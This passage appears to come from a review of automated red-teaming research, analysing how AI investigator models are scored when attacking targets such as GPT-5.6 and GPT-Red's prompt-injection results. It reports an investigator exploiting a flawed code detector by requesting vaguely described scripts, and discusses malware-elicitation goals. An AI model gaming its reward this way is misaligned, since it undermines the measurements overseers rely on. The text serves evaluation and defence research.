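Investigators succeeded at the same goal in the paper's single-goal experiments, where the instructions did mention the image and the detector itself supplied the reward. The comparison isn't perfect, because those investigators also trained on the goal, but it shows that target models can be made to produce the behavior and that the detector can recognize it.

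If the trained and untrained investigators both score zero, that is a reason to suspect the test, but not proof that it is faulty. In Yin and colleagues' prompt-injection experiments, RL-Hammer and the untrained model both scored zero on GPT-5.6-Terra, but the test was fine, because a better investigator succeeded. A simple check is to give the judge a response that certainly shows the behavior. If the judge rejects it, the zero is meaningless. This check is harder for a concealed behavior, because the auditor may not have a confirmed example.

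Broken goals also distort averages. Suppose all six held-out goals count equally and two of them could never score above zero. Over the other four, the trained investigator would average 44% and the untrained one 31%, so the benefit of training would be 13 points instead of 8.5.

Detectors can be wrong in less obvious ways. For the goal of eliciting malware, the detector only checks whether the response contains code, because no simple program can decide whether code is malicious. Padmakumar and colleagues read the responses marked as failures and found many that did contain code, some of it in languages the detector doesn't cover. They also found the opposite error, where a model declined the request but supplied related code, so the malware score could be too high or too low.

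When this detector supplied the reward in the single-goal experiments, the investigator learned to exploit the flawed reward by asking for a vaguely described script, which was often enough to get some code. Padmakumar and colleagues saw little of this exploitation when they used the yes-or-no questions as the training judge. But using a separate judge for the test creates a second definition of the behavior, which can diverge from the one used in training.

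The zero scores reflect a failed measurement, so the investigator's skill at those goals is unknown. More training would only make the investigator better at the altered task. If only the detector is wrong, the tester can correct it and rescore the saved responses without querying the target again. If the description has changed the task, the tester needs to fix the description and collect new attempts.

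### A target trained on the investigator's attacks

Developers make the last change on purpose, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues then ran GPT-Red against each model from GPT-5.3 onward in their copy of the public competition. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% on GPT-5.6.

The 84% against GPT-5.1 may not be comparable with the much lower figure for GPT-5.6. OpenAI describes the 84% as a share of scenarios, while the GPT-5.6 figure is an average over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 34% of the time. The steady decline from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 is better evidence that something changed, because those results all use the same measure.

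Either GPT-5.6 is hard to attack, or GPT-Red had run out of attacks that GPT-5.6 doesn't recognize. Several results favor the first explanation. When Wallace and colleagues reran the competition's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, none succeeded, though they counted one apparent success as a grading error. GPT-Red didn't write those attacks, so GPT-5.6 must have learned more than how to recognize GPT-Red's style. However, people wrote them to beat other models, and old attacks often fail on newer targets.

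OpenAI also kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training, including one data set from each kind of task and all coding-agent material. It sorted a collection of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on an earlier target, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one. Its resistance generalized, but at least 11% of the attacks in each test still counted as successes, and probably far more in some tests. Some of these may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues warn that noise keeps any model from a perfect score on some tests. Even so, these stored attacks did better than the fresh ones in the competition scenarios. The figure of under 4% may reflect those scenarios as much as GPT-5.6's resistance.

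The timing of the test favors the second explanation. GPT-Red trained against targets only up to GPT-5.5, so it could not adapt to GPT-5.6's new defenses. In the self-play experiments, the attacker's success fell whenever the target learned to resist an approach and recovered when the attacker found another. A test run right after the target adapts therefore measures the attacker before it has found a new approach. The effect on particular attacks can be large. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks in one class of chat attack that GPT-Red uses, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

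Outside evidence shows that at least some versions of GPT-5.6 can be broken. Yin and colleagues trained a small investigator on GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and it reached a success@10 of 93.8% on Luna and 45.0% on Terra. On GPT-5.6-Sol, a more robust model that it hadn't trained on, it succeeded in only 2.9% of attempts, close to GPT-Red's result.

Wallace and colleagues don't say which version they tested. If it was Sol, the two studies roughly agree, and nobody has published an attempt to train an investigator against Sol. If it was Luna or Terra, a small investigator trained on the target found weaknesses that a far more expensive one missed. However, the studies used different benchmarks and different reasoning effort for the target (high for OpenAI, medium for Yin and colleagues). Effort alone probably doesn't explain the different results, since it made little difference on GPT-5.6-Terra.

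Both explanations are probably partly right. GPT-5.6 resists attacks it never trained on, but GPT-Red's success rate still can't be used to estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed. To the extent that weaknesses remain, the policy failed, because the reward had worked well on earlier models and the measurement seems sound. However, a success rate this low could consist largely of grading errors.

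The obvious next experiment is to continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI hasn't reported doing. This should avoid a cold start, because at a 3% success rate, spread evenly, about 22% of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure. The successful training stage against GPT-5.6-Terra began at a lower rate, 1.9%. If GPT-Red's success rate climbed quickly, the low starting figure would mostly reflect an outdated attacker. If it stayed low through a long run, and a second investigator whose attacks had never been used to train GPT-5.6 did no better, there would be much stronger evidence that GPT-5.6 is robust.
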